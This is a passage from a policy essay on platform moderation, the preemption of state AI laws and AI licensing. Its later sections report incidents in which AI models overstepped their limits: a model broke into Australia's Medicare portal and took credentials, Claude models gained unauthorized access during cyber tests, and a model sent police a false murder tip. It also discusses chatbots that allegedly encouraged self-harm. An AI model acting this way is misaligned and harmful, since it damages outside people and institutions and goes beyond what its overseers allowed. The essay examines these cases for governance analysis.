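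Ranking is an easier task. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2 percent of tweets that the AI scored highest, so human moderators could find many of them without reading everything. The researchers estimated that preventing 80 percent of exposure to hate in English would cost about 1.3 percent of Twitter's global revenue. Doing the same in all eight languages would cost 7.9 percent. Twitter could afford that, but it is a lot to spend on a harm that mostly falls on people outside the company.

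Meta moved in the other direction in January 2025, as Donald Trump returned to the presidency, when Zuckerberg announced that its filters would concentrate on illegal and severe violations to make fewer mistakes. Facebook's removals for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million in the second half of 2025. Some of the posts it now leaves up are presumably harmless. Human Rights Myanmar could not establish how the change affected Myanmar, and outsiders cannot easily check because Facebook's enforcement reports give only worldwide totals.

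### Supervision by the country of establishment

In the European Union, the country where a platform is established has the main responsibility for supervising it. Google, Meta and TikTok all have their main European establishment in Ireland. In 2021, Austria passed a law that required platforms, including foreign ones, to set up procedures for reporting and checking potentially illegal posts. The Austrian regulator KommAustria declared that the law covered services of all three companies, and the dispute reached the EU's highest court (Lacourt, 2023, *CJEU judgment*).

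In *Google Ireland v KommAustria*, the Court of Justice of the EU sided with the companies. According to the court's *Combating illegal content on the Internet* (2023), a member state may not impose "general and abstract" obligations on a platform established in another member state. Otherwise a platform might have to follow 27 sets of rules, and the free movement of services would suffer. Austria can still act against a particular service in a particular case, normally after asking the home country to do so first. In May 2024, the court applied the same principle to Italian rules for companies such as Airbnb, as Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of EU reaffirms principle of free movement of services* reported.

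For Austria, this works much like a ceiling, except that the power goes to another country rather than to a higher level of government. Ireland resembles the upstream governments in the river studies. It has the platforms' jobs and taxes, while most of their European users live elsewhere. That gives Ireland a reason to be lenient, but doesn't prove that Ireland is lenient.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, reduces this problem for the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission now enforces their most demanding duties itself, can take over other cases against them, and can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover. Smaller platforms remain mainly the responsibility of their home countries. The Commission answers to all the member states, including those where the harm occurs, so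 it has less reason than Ireland to favour a platform's host country, though it may still know little about what people are posting in Latvian.

### Channels for people in Europe

The Act also gives people outside the company several ways to reach it, including through *trusted flaggers*, which are organizations with expertise in some kind of illegal content. A national authority certifies them, and platforms must handle their notices first. Facebook's voluntary "trusted partner" programme in Ethiopia suggests why a legal duty might help. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports that Ethiopian partners found the company complacent about the posts they flagged. Facebook staff told one partner that they were not "arbiters of truth." Priority handling would not guarantee a better answer, since the platform still decides whether to remove the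 post.

The largest platforms must also assess each year how their services could contribute to illegal content or damage fundamental rights, and reduce those risks. They must do the same before launching a feature that could seriously affect those risks, which matters for AI tools like the one that made sexualised images on X. This comes closer to an approval process than anything Facebook faced in Myanmar, but the company writes the assessment itself and doesn't need anyone's consent to launch.

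Users who disagree with a moderation decision can appeal to the platform and then take the dispute to a certified outside body. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, cites Commission figures showing that users contested 165 million decisions and platforms reversed nearly 50 million of them, about 30 percent. Those reversals mostly help people whose posts or accounts a platform wrongly restricted.

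The outside bodies handle far fewer cases. The Commission counted just over 1,800 that they had reviewed. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025 and found about 3,300 of them to be within its scope. It also accepts complaints about posts that a platform has left up, so both the author of a deleted post and the target of a hateful one can use it.

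The Centre ruled on about 1,500 disputes in that period and overturned more than three quarters of the platforms' decisions, according to Jahangir's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*. Users choose which decisions to contest, and the Centre overturned some for reasons other than error, so this share does not measure how often moderation is wrong in general. Platforms often do not send the Centre the disputed content. In cases about suspended accounts, they are nearly always "unable or unwilling" to provide it, according to Appeals Centre Europe. YouTube replied that the Centre lacked adequate privacy safeguards for users' data, The Sun's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases* reported. The Centre's rulings do not bind the platforms.

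These channels probably correct many individual mistakes, but only a few of those corrections come from outside the company. The channels are also of little use to Rohingya people in Myanmar, because the Act protects people in the EU.

### The Kenyan case

People outside Europe may have to go to court. In autumn 2021, during Ethiopia's civil war, a viral Facebook post identified the chemistry professor Meareg Amare as Tigrayan and linked him to a rebel party. Three weeks after the first post against him, a group of men followed him home from his university and shot him dead. In December 2022, his son Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Kenya together with Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian who worked for Amnesty International, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organization. They allege that Facebook's algorithms amplified hateful posts during the war. They want Meta to set up two funds for victims, worth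 £1.8 billion in total, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025).

On 3 April 2025, Kenya's High Court ruled that it could hear the case against Meta, partly because a contractor, Sama, had been reviewing Facebook content in Nairobi when the petitioners sued. Meta had argued that it was not registered in Kenya and that its terms of service sent such disputes to American courts. The court also found that the case raised new questions about fundamental rights, and sent it to a panel of several judges (Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness*, 2025). Meta's lawyers immediately asked for permission to appeal.

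The ruling settled where the petitioners may sue but did not decide whether Meta is responsible for the death. By November 2026, almost four years after they filed the case, the two sides were still arguing over what evidence the court should consider. The court was due to hear Meta's objections to new material on 12 November. Gathimba writes that the truce in Tigray has since collapsed. Even if the petitioners win, the judgment will come too late to influence how Facebook moderated content during the first war, and it may also come too late for the next one.

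The reasoning could also give companies an incentive to move moderation out of Kenya, since reviewing posts in Nairobi would expose them to Kenyan courts. Moderators in the region, however, are more likely to understand the posts. Meta told the court that Sama had stopped the work in March 2023, three months after the petitioners filed their case, but the timing does not show that the case was the reason. A rule based on where the harm occurs or where the users live would avoid this incentive.

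### Should harmed countries control moderation?

Giving Myanmar's government control over Facebook in 2017 would probably have made matters worse, because the government was among those harming the Rohingya. UN investigators later found that the army had secretly run a network of Facebook pages that spread fear and hatred of the Rohingya, as The Star's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024) reported. The government also set aside more than 6.4 billion kyat for a team to monitor social media, and was drafting a hate speech law that, in the UN fact-finding mission's view, would have criminalized more speech than international law allows.

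Distance from the harm can be an advantage in one respect, because even an office in the country can give such a government leverage. Some of BSR's interviewees feared that officials would threaten local employees or seize equipment to get posts deleted or obtain users' data. BSR doubted whether Facebook could have banned the generals if it had employed staff in Myanmar.

Democracies can abuse these powers too. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Kenya's High Court struck down a law that let a state committee order websites blocked without a judge's approval. A government may also side with the company. Gathimba argues that Kenya's government has effectively done this in the Ethiopian case because it wants outsourcing jobs.

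The objection is therefore strong against letting governments order whole categories of posts removed, but much weaker against most of what Myanmar's civil society groups asked for. Facebook could have hired more Burmese speakers, created an emergency contact and published figures for the country without giving the army any control. Most of the people BSR consulted in Myanmar worried more about violence than about excessive deletion. One said that "our proximity to offline harm is much greater" than that of people abroad who worried about free expression.

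Politics can also influence decisions made in the United States, as the timing of Meta's change in 2025 suggests. Outside appeals and lawsuits let people challenge the company without giving a minister control, but they need independent judges and certifiers. Tekle says he fears for his safety and cannot return to Ethiopia, so a court in a neighbouring country may be more useful to him than one at home. Where courts are independent, they could reasonably order a platform to remove a specific post that incites violence, after hearing both sides. Elsewhere, the company should keep the final decision, but people in the country need a quick way to reach someone at the company who can read their language.

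## Federal law in place of state law: preemption of AI rules

Under EU law, Austria cannot impose its own general rules on platforms established in Ireland. An American state could be in a similar position if Congress barred it from regulating AI companies, although its voters help elect Congress.

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law preempting state AI rules. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced AI models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). An executive order that President Donald Trump signed in December 2025 directs federal agencies, but it cannot repeal a state statute. The other proposals are bills, drafts or outlines, and any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the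 Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the election could bring a federal standard.

### What each proposal would displace

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing laws specific to AI for ten years. States could still have enforced general laws that treat AI like anything else. The bill had no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. In July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium (Greenberg Traurig, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework*, 2025). A senator could vote to remove it and still support some federal preemption. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who moved the amendment, has since proposed a federal law that would preempt state rules on how developers of the most advanced models manage catastrophic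 risk, according to a summary from her office.

Trump then tried to achieve some of this without Congress. His order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it restricts broadband grants to states whose laws the administration objects to, as Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting ‘cumbersome’ state AI regulation* (2025) reported. The restriction discourages states from protecting their residents from AI, because they may lose money for internet connections if they do. The administration also promised to draft a preemption bill for Congress. The draft was to leave state child-safety laws alone, according to EducationCounsel's *E-Update for December 22, 2025* (2025).

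In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), it would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws on advanced models by creating similar national duties. It would simply preempt others, including a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Voluntary standards would replace a California rule that large AI companies must watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate.

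Roll Call noted that the draft does not distinguish federalizing a state law from preempting it. In either case the state law stops applying, and the federal version may differ from it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft changed the penalty structure and the definition of a critical safety incident.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill in July. Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning what they disclose about catastrophic risks, how outsiders check their management of those risks, and which incidents they report. A court could read "new" as sparing existing laws, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) gives the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the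 clause targets. The July bill would displace fewer laws than the June draft, but the displacement could be permanent because Section 9 has no expiry date.

Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, welcomed the narrower preemption in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, and said whistleblowers would have no way to report a violation. The June draft had protected whistleblowers from retaliation. States could probably keep their own protections, though, because the wording of Section 9 covers reports by a developer and not by its employees.

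In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would override state AI laws. As of mid-September, the negotiators had published no text, so nobody outside the talks could tell which state laws it would override. In October, Politico published a bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which would also override some state laws. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

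On 19 November, three other House members, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, outlined the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it left room for her state to set its own safeguards. The three are still writing the bill. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act the same day, with the full text to follow. The July wording may therefore change.

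| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | State rules it would displace | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium (2025) | Removed by the Senate | Nearly all laws specific to AI, for ten years | Ceiling |
| Executive order (December 2025) | Signed | None by itself; it relies on lawsuits and grant conditions | Neither |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Discussion draft | Laws specifically on model development, for three years | Ceiling with exceptions |
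| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Introduced; update in preparation | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside checks and incident reports | Ceiling with exceptions |
| Senate negotiators' bill (September 2026) | Under negotiation | AI laws, to an unknown extent | Unclear |
| Anthropic's bill (October 2026) | Circulated privately, then leaked | Some state laws | Unclear |
| SAFE AI Act (November 2026) | Outline | None that are stronger, according to its sponsors | Floor |

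A ceiling with exceptions can be close to a floor or close to a complete ban, depending on what the exceptions cover. The June draft exempts general laws and laws on the use of AI, and it has a time limit. It would also let state attorneys general enforce the federal standard and receive the companies' confidential reports. Trahan's office argued that the federal government would then not be "a single point of failure." That is true of enforcement, but if the federal standard were too weak, the state attorneys general could only enforce that weak standard.

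### The case for a single national rule

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want a uniform standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to Capitol Releases. Their case rests on three premises:

1. AI models cross state lines.
2. Fifty rulebooks cost more than they protect.
3. Without a federal rule, one large state can in effect govern the others.

The first premise is true, but it is also true of cars and food, which states regulate in some respects. It supports preempting state rules on training more strongly than state rules on use. A company trains a model once, at great expense, and cannot sensibly train a different one for Vermont. It can much more easily adjust the finished product for users there, for instance by checking their age or switching off a feature.

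The second premise requires a comparison of costs and benefits that none of the bills contains. Only three states so far have rules for the most advanced models, and their requirements overlap. A company that meets the strictest version of each requirement has done most of the work of complying with all three. California places its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year, which can afford lawyers. The cost argument is much stronger against California's law on training data, which, as Trahan's office points out, applies to developers of any size, including start-ups and people who release models for free.

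The third premise is also well founded. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing its law on advanced models will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. A company that changes its safety practices to satisfy California will probably use the same practices for everyone. People in Texas are then affected by a Californian rule even though they cannot vote in California.

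The complaint is that California sets the rules while people elsewhere may pay more or wait longer for a product. The Constitution gives them only limited protection. In 2023, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs bred in cramped conditions, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, whose farmers bear much of the cost.

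AI differs from pork because many leading developers are in California. The state would lose jobs and tax revenue if it regulated them too strictly, while much of the protection would go to people in other states. Olson's reasoning implies that a state in that position will regulate too little. Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of a stricter AI safety bill in 2024 fits this prediction, although he could have vetoed it because he thought it was a bad bill. The premise is more convincing for Illinois, which can protect its residents largely at the expense of companies elsewhere.

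A federal floor would not address the third premise, since California could still set stricter rules. Someone who accepts the premise therefore has a reason to want a federal ceiling, but only on rules that companies must in practice follow everywhere. If a company can follow a state's rule in that state alone, the rule does not govern people elsewhere.

### Development or use? A chatbot that harms teenagers

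The June draft relies on a distinction between laws on developing a model and laws on using it. *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, assigns rules specifically about development to the federal government and leaves use and deployment to the states. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* questions where to draw the line between the two.

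Suppose a company in California trains a chatbot to be warm and agreeable so that people talk to it for longer. In Ohio, several teenagers tell it that they want to hurt themselves, and it goes along with them. The teenagers and their families bear most of the harm, and Ohio's hospitals, schools and public health insurance bear some of the cost. The company pays if it loses or settles a lawsuit, or if it loses customers. Congress bears none of these costs, and Ohio voters elect 15 of the 435 House members.

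The fault could lie in development, if the company rewarded agreeable answers in training or never tested how the model responds to talk of self-harm. It could also lie in use, if the company offered an adult product to teenagers without checking their age. The company could often fix the same fault at either stage, by retraining the model or by adding a filter that interrupts the conversation and gives the number of a crisis line.

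The table shows what Ohio could probably do under four of the proposals. The entries for the SAFE AI Act rely on its sponsors' promise that states may adopt stronger protections.

| Ohio's response | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act (July) | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require different training | No | Not for three years | Probably | Yes |
| Require a crisis-line filter | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
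| Require the company to report such cases | No | Probably | Yes for minors, doubtful for adults | Yes |
| Sue under general consumer law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Let families sue over a defective product | Probably | Yes | Probably | Yes |

Under the June draft, Ohio could require the filter but not the retraining, even if retraining worked better. Ohio could try to get around this by banning any chatbot offered in the state from encouraging self-harm. That rule would regulate the finished product and let the company decide how to comply. But if the company could comply only by retraining the model, it could argue that the rule in fact regulated development.

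The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, seems to let a state demand a safer design while limiting its power to find out whether the design is safe, because Section 9 restricts state rules on disclosure, outside checks and incident reports. A court might still find that a state design rule obstructs the federal scheme. The restriction mostly doesn't affect state laws on harm to teenagers, because Section 9 exempts laws that protect minors from AI.

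A 19-year-old user has less protection. The restriction on incident reports covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model," including the failure of a safety measure, and is not clearly limited to catastrophes. A state law that made developers report every suicide linked to a chatbot might therefore apply when the victim was 17 but not when the victim was 19. Obernolte and Trahan may not have intended this, since the official summary describes a bill about catastrophic risk, and adding a few words to the bill would fix the problem.

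The federal government would not receive those reports in the state's place. The bill defines a critical safety incident as the theft of a model, a loss of control over it, certain kinds of deception by the model, or harm from a catastrophe. A catastrophe requires a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so separate suicides would not be added together to reach the threshold.

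Lawsuits by families are also less secure under the July bill than under the June draft. Trahan's office said the June draft would preserve common-law claims, including product liability, but Section 9 of the July bill does not mention them. They would probably survive under its exception for general laws and "other requirements" that do not target AI developers. However, the Supreme Court held in *Riegel* that a ban on state "requirements" for medical devices can bar lawsuits too, so naming the claims Congress wants to keep would be safer.

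### The state suits against OpenAI

States have already used general law against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued it on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. Tech Policy Press reported both sides in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

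These are allegations that OpenAI may defeat, but they are still good evidence that a state can respond to a harm among its residents without having approved the product or passed a law specifically about it. Most state attorneys general are elected, so local anger reaches them quickly. Their suits can force the company to hand over internal documents, and may cost it enough that it changes the product.

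General law is a limited substitute for AI rules. The suits came after the alleged harm and may take years. A judge applying a consumer law decides whether the company misled people, not how a chatbot should treat a suicidal teenager. If nine states win nine different court orders, OpenAI could face much the same patchwork that preemption was supposed to prevent. OpenAI's wish for industry-wide policies is reasonable for avoiding that patchwork, provided the states have a say in them.

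Both Obernolte–Trahan texts would generally allow suits of this kind, but the July bill could still restrict the remedy. Settlements with attorneys general often require outside audits, and Section 9 covers some orders as well as statutes. An order to audit how ChatGPT treats children should fall under the exception for minors, but an order to audit how well a developer controls catastrophic risk would be much harder to defend.

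### Driverless cars

Federal law already limits what states can require of a car. Once NHTSA has set a safety standard for an aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state cannot have a different one, though injured people can generally still sue. NHTSA has no standard for how well an automated system must drive, which leaves California's DMV free to judge that itself.

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill pending in the House, would bar states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated driving systems. It revives the division of powers in a bill that the House passed in 2017 and the Senate never voted on. That bill left states in charge of traffic law, registration, licensing and insurance, as long as they did not use these powers to unreasonably restrict a vehicle's design or performance.

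If the new bill became law with the same division of authority, California could still fine a company whose robotaxi blocked a fire engine, because that is traffic law. The DMV's permits would be more vulnerable to preemption, because the department's test of unreasonable risk is a judgement about performance, as was its order barring Waymo from freeways. If California lost the power to make such judgements, it would have to ask NHTSA to act, much as San Francisco now has to ask the state.

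The bill would move decisions from a state that receives reports of stoppages to NHTSA, which does not routinely receive them because its reporting order leaves out unplanned stops. Kevin Mullin's proposal for federal standards on emergency crews would fill part of this gap. Congress could also keep the present rule, under which states lose their power over an aspect of performance only after NHTSA sets a standard for it.

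### When a national decision is closer to the harm

Preemption can create a mismatch between who approves an AI deployment and who bears its harms, but for catastrophic risks it can also reduce one. Suppose that an AI model helps someone release a dangerous pathogen, and that the harm spreads evenly across the country. California has about 12 percent of the American population, so it would bear about 12 percent of the harm. Suppose also, for illustration, that California receives half of the model's benefits because the developer, its staff and its investors are there. If California considered only its own residents, it would accept the model whenever the total benefits exceeded 24 percent (0.12/0.5) of the total harms. Congress represents everyone who would benefit or suffer, so it has less reason to accept a model whose harms exceed its benefits.

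That argument supports a federal rule but does not by itself support a ceiling. A federal floor would also protect people everywhere from a lax California, and it would let a worried state add protections if Congress set the floor too low. The best reason for a ceiling is the third premise, that a stricter state may burden people elsewhere. A ceiling over catastrophic-risk rules is therefore defensible if the federal standard is strong and Congress keeps it updated. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, doubts that Congress will keep it updated. In a statement that Roll Call quoted, he described state lawmakers as a backstop on technology "even as Congress has stalled."

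In the case of the Ohio teenagers, by contrast, the harm falls within one state, whose hospitals and schools see it first, and the company could change its product there without changing it elsewhere. The 2025 moratorium would have taken away Ohio's power to write AI rules without giving any federal agency the job. Ohio could probably have shown a mismatch by pointing to laws it would otherwise have enforced, since a decision a state has already made is much better evidence than a guess about what a better-informed Congress would do. The June draft would have caused the same kind of problem, but only for faults in training and only for three years. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem for children but leaves some doubt about adults.

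Trahan's office compared the June draft to the Clean Air Act, in which federal and state governments share enforcement. The Act generally forbids states to set their own emission standards for new cars, but, unlike the draft, it lets California ask the EPA for permission to set stricter ones, which other states may then copy. Carmakers therefore face at most two standards instead of fifty. An AI law could similarly let any state that shows an unusual local harm ask for an exemption. Such permission can be revoked, however, as it was in 2025, when Congress and Trump revoked several that the EPA had granted to California.

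## One approval for every use: licensing AI models

Preemption settles which government decides about AI. Lawmakers must also choose whether that government should approve each model once (model-level approval), approve each use separately (use-level approval), or do both. If a country does both, a developer might need approval before it releases a model, and a hospital supplier that builds a triage tool on the model might need separate approval for the tool.

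### What a test of the model cannot settle

Suppose a model makes a serious mistake, such as entering a wrong figure in a record, once in every 100,000 actions. If 5,000 unrelated organizations together use it for a million actions a day, it will make about ten such mistakes a day. An average organization, with 200 actions a day, will see one about every 500 days and will probably take it for a fluke.

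A licensing authority would first have to estimate a model's error rate. If the model makes an average of one mistake per 100,000 actions, a test of 10,000 actions has a 90 percent chance of showing none. But testers can run the model automatically, and if it completes about 300,000 actions without a mistake, they can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below one in 100,000.

Even an authority that knew the rate exactly would not know how much harm the model will do. Suppose that every action saves its user $1, that a mistake costs $100 in an office, where a colleague usually spots it, and that it costs $500,000 on average in a hospital, where it can change a dose:

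| Setting | Actions a day | Mistakes a day | Benefit a day | Harm a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offices | 990,000 | 9.9 | $990,000 | $990 |
| Hospitals | 10,000 | 0.1 | $10,000 | $50,000 |

Hospitals account for 1 percent of the use and 98 percent of the harm. If the authority can only approve or reject the model, it should approve it, because the total benefit is about 20 times the total harm. The best decision, however, is to allow the model in offices and keep it out of hospitals until someone there checks its work. The authority could write that into the licence, but it would then be deciding about individual uses and would need to know about hospitals. If hospitals doubled their use after the release, the total harm would almost double, even though the model had not changed.

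The error rate also depends on the setting. In one exercise, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had turned on internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in these tests.

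The rate in Anthropic's own records is very different. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other work. The search found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems, and no other cases of similar or worse severity. The two figures involve different models, and a first scan for signs of internet access flagged only 9.2 million of the transcripts, so in most of the others the model probably had no way to reach an outsider. An average over all the transcripts would therefore have been a poor predictor of what happened in the British test.

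### Who decides under each design

The European Union's AI Act divides supervision between two levels. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. Developers of the most powerful ones must notify the Commission, test for large-scale risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this group. Developers do not need approval before releasing a model, but the AI Office has been able to enforce their duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a model off the European market, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

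National authorities supervise most *high-risk* uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. The company that builds such a system must check that it meets the Act's requirements, usually without an outside reviewer. Those duties were to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys. The AI Office can therefore enforce the rules for models for 16 months before most of the rules for high-risk uses apply. A job applicant rejected by faulty software during that period must rely on older laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination.

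If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, the Act lets it ask the AI Office to obtain that information. Companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office about its developer, but the rejected applicant can complain only to the national authority, which might not trace the fault back to the model.

No federal law in the United States requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. One Senate bill would give the federal government access to a model 45 days before its release. Officials could then find problems while the developer can still fix them, but access alone would not let them block the release. Stan writes that the bill Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar have been negotiating would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, and that the company could challenge the decision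 in federal court. The bill would cover only the most advanced models, which in the United States are those of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts who verify and test the models, but the negotiators had not settled who would run the tests.

Anthropic's bill puts the burden of proof on the government. According to The Next Web, officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the evaluators who test models would need no licence. Such a risk is hard to prove for a model that nobody outside the company has used. A model in doubt could stay off the market under the Senate draft while the company sued, but Anthropic's bill would let it go on sale unless the government had already won in court.

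Another bill, from the House, would authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky models after their release, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in July in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Officials could then use evidence from real uses, which tests before release cannot supply, but some of the harm would already have happened.

Companies have also made voluntary commitments. Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI were among those that signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) lists four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by company boards, and reports that the White House was considering whether to make them binding. The accord also promises protections against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems, and Trump plans a 10-person board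 to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh, since an independent auditor may find what a company has missed. But an auditor that the company chooses and pays would have the same commercial reason to be lenient that Europe's device certifiers have.

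| Design | Who decides | On what evidence | Who is heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | The developer at release; the AI Office afterwards | The developer's tests and documents; the AI Office's own tests | Developers, a panel of independent scientists, companies that build on the model |
| EU, high-risk uses (mostly from December 2027) | Usually the company that builds the system; a national authority afterwards | The company's own assessment; inspections | Anyone with grounds to complain |
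| Senate bill on 45-day access | The developer, if access is all the government gets | Tests before release | The developer and federal officials |
| Senate negotiators' draft | The federal government, then a court if the company sues | Safety tests, by testers still in dispute | The developer |
| Anthropic's bill | A court, at the government's request | Proof of an imminent catastrophic risk | The government and the developer |
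| Accord of September 2026 | The developer | Internal and outside audits | Auditors and the company's board |

In the American proposals, as the press has described them, a company can contest a refusal, but a hospital or a city cannot contest a release. An official can therefore expect a lawsuit from one of the richest companies in the world for blocking a model, but none for approving it, at least until something goes wrong.

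### The Medicare portal

Most of these designs apply to models that a developer puts on the market. But on 19 June 2026, Australian time, a model that OpenAI never intended to release broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's Medicare health insurance.

OpenAI was training and evaluating the model without the full safeguards of its public products. The model's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. In a statement quoted at length in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), OpenAI said the model was supposed to use published statistics. When it had trouble finding them, it got into the non-public part of Medicare's statistics service, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model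 had reached anyone's medical records. Its review also found activity at three other Australian public bodies. In one case, agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health agency's reporting system.

Documents tabled in Australia's parliament show where the time went before the government knew. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates:

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
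|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff see the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learned of the breach | 92 |

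The first 54 days of the delay are partly excusable, because OpenAI found the incident only when it reviewed billions of training and test runs. The next 29 are harder to defend, since the company already knew and needed only to send a message. When it did, it wrote to an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public. The Australian government was responsible for the last nine days.

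The email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys, but OpenAI's public statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime. Still, like California's DMV after the Cruise collision, Services Australia got its first account from the company responsible.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who made the breach public at the United Nations, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). OpenAI largely agreed, and in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) it apologized for the access and the response, and called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident." Albanese then described the company as constructive and open in its dealings with the government since the disclosure, according to Xinhua's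 *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model already on the market, filled in a form on the Philadelphia police website PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com. The model indicated that it might have information about a killing, but it had none. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that Anthropic had told the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages.

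The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them 81 days after it was sent. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date of that contact as 7 October. The police searched the website's records and found that the tip had ended up as spam and never reached them. They said in a statement that technology companies "must take all appropriate steps necessary" to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

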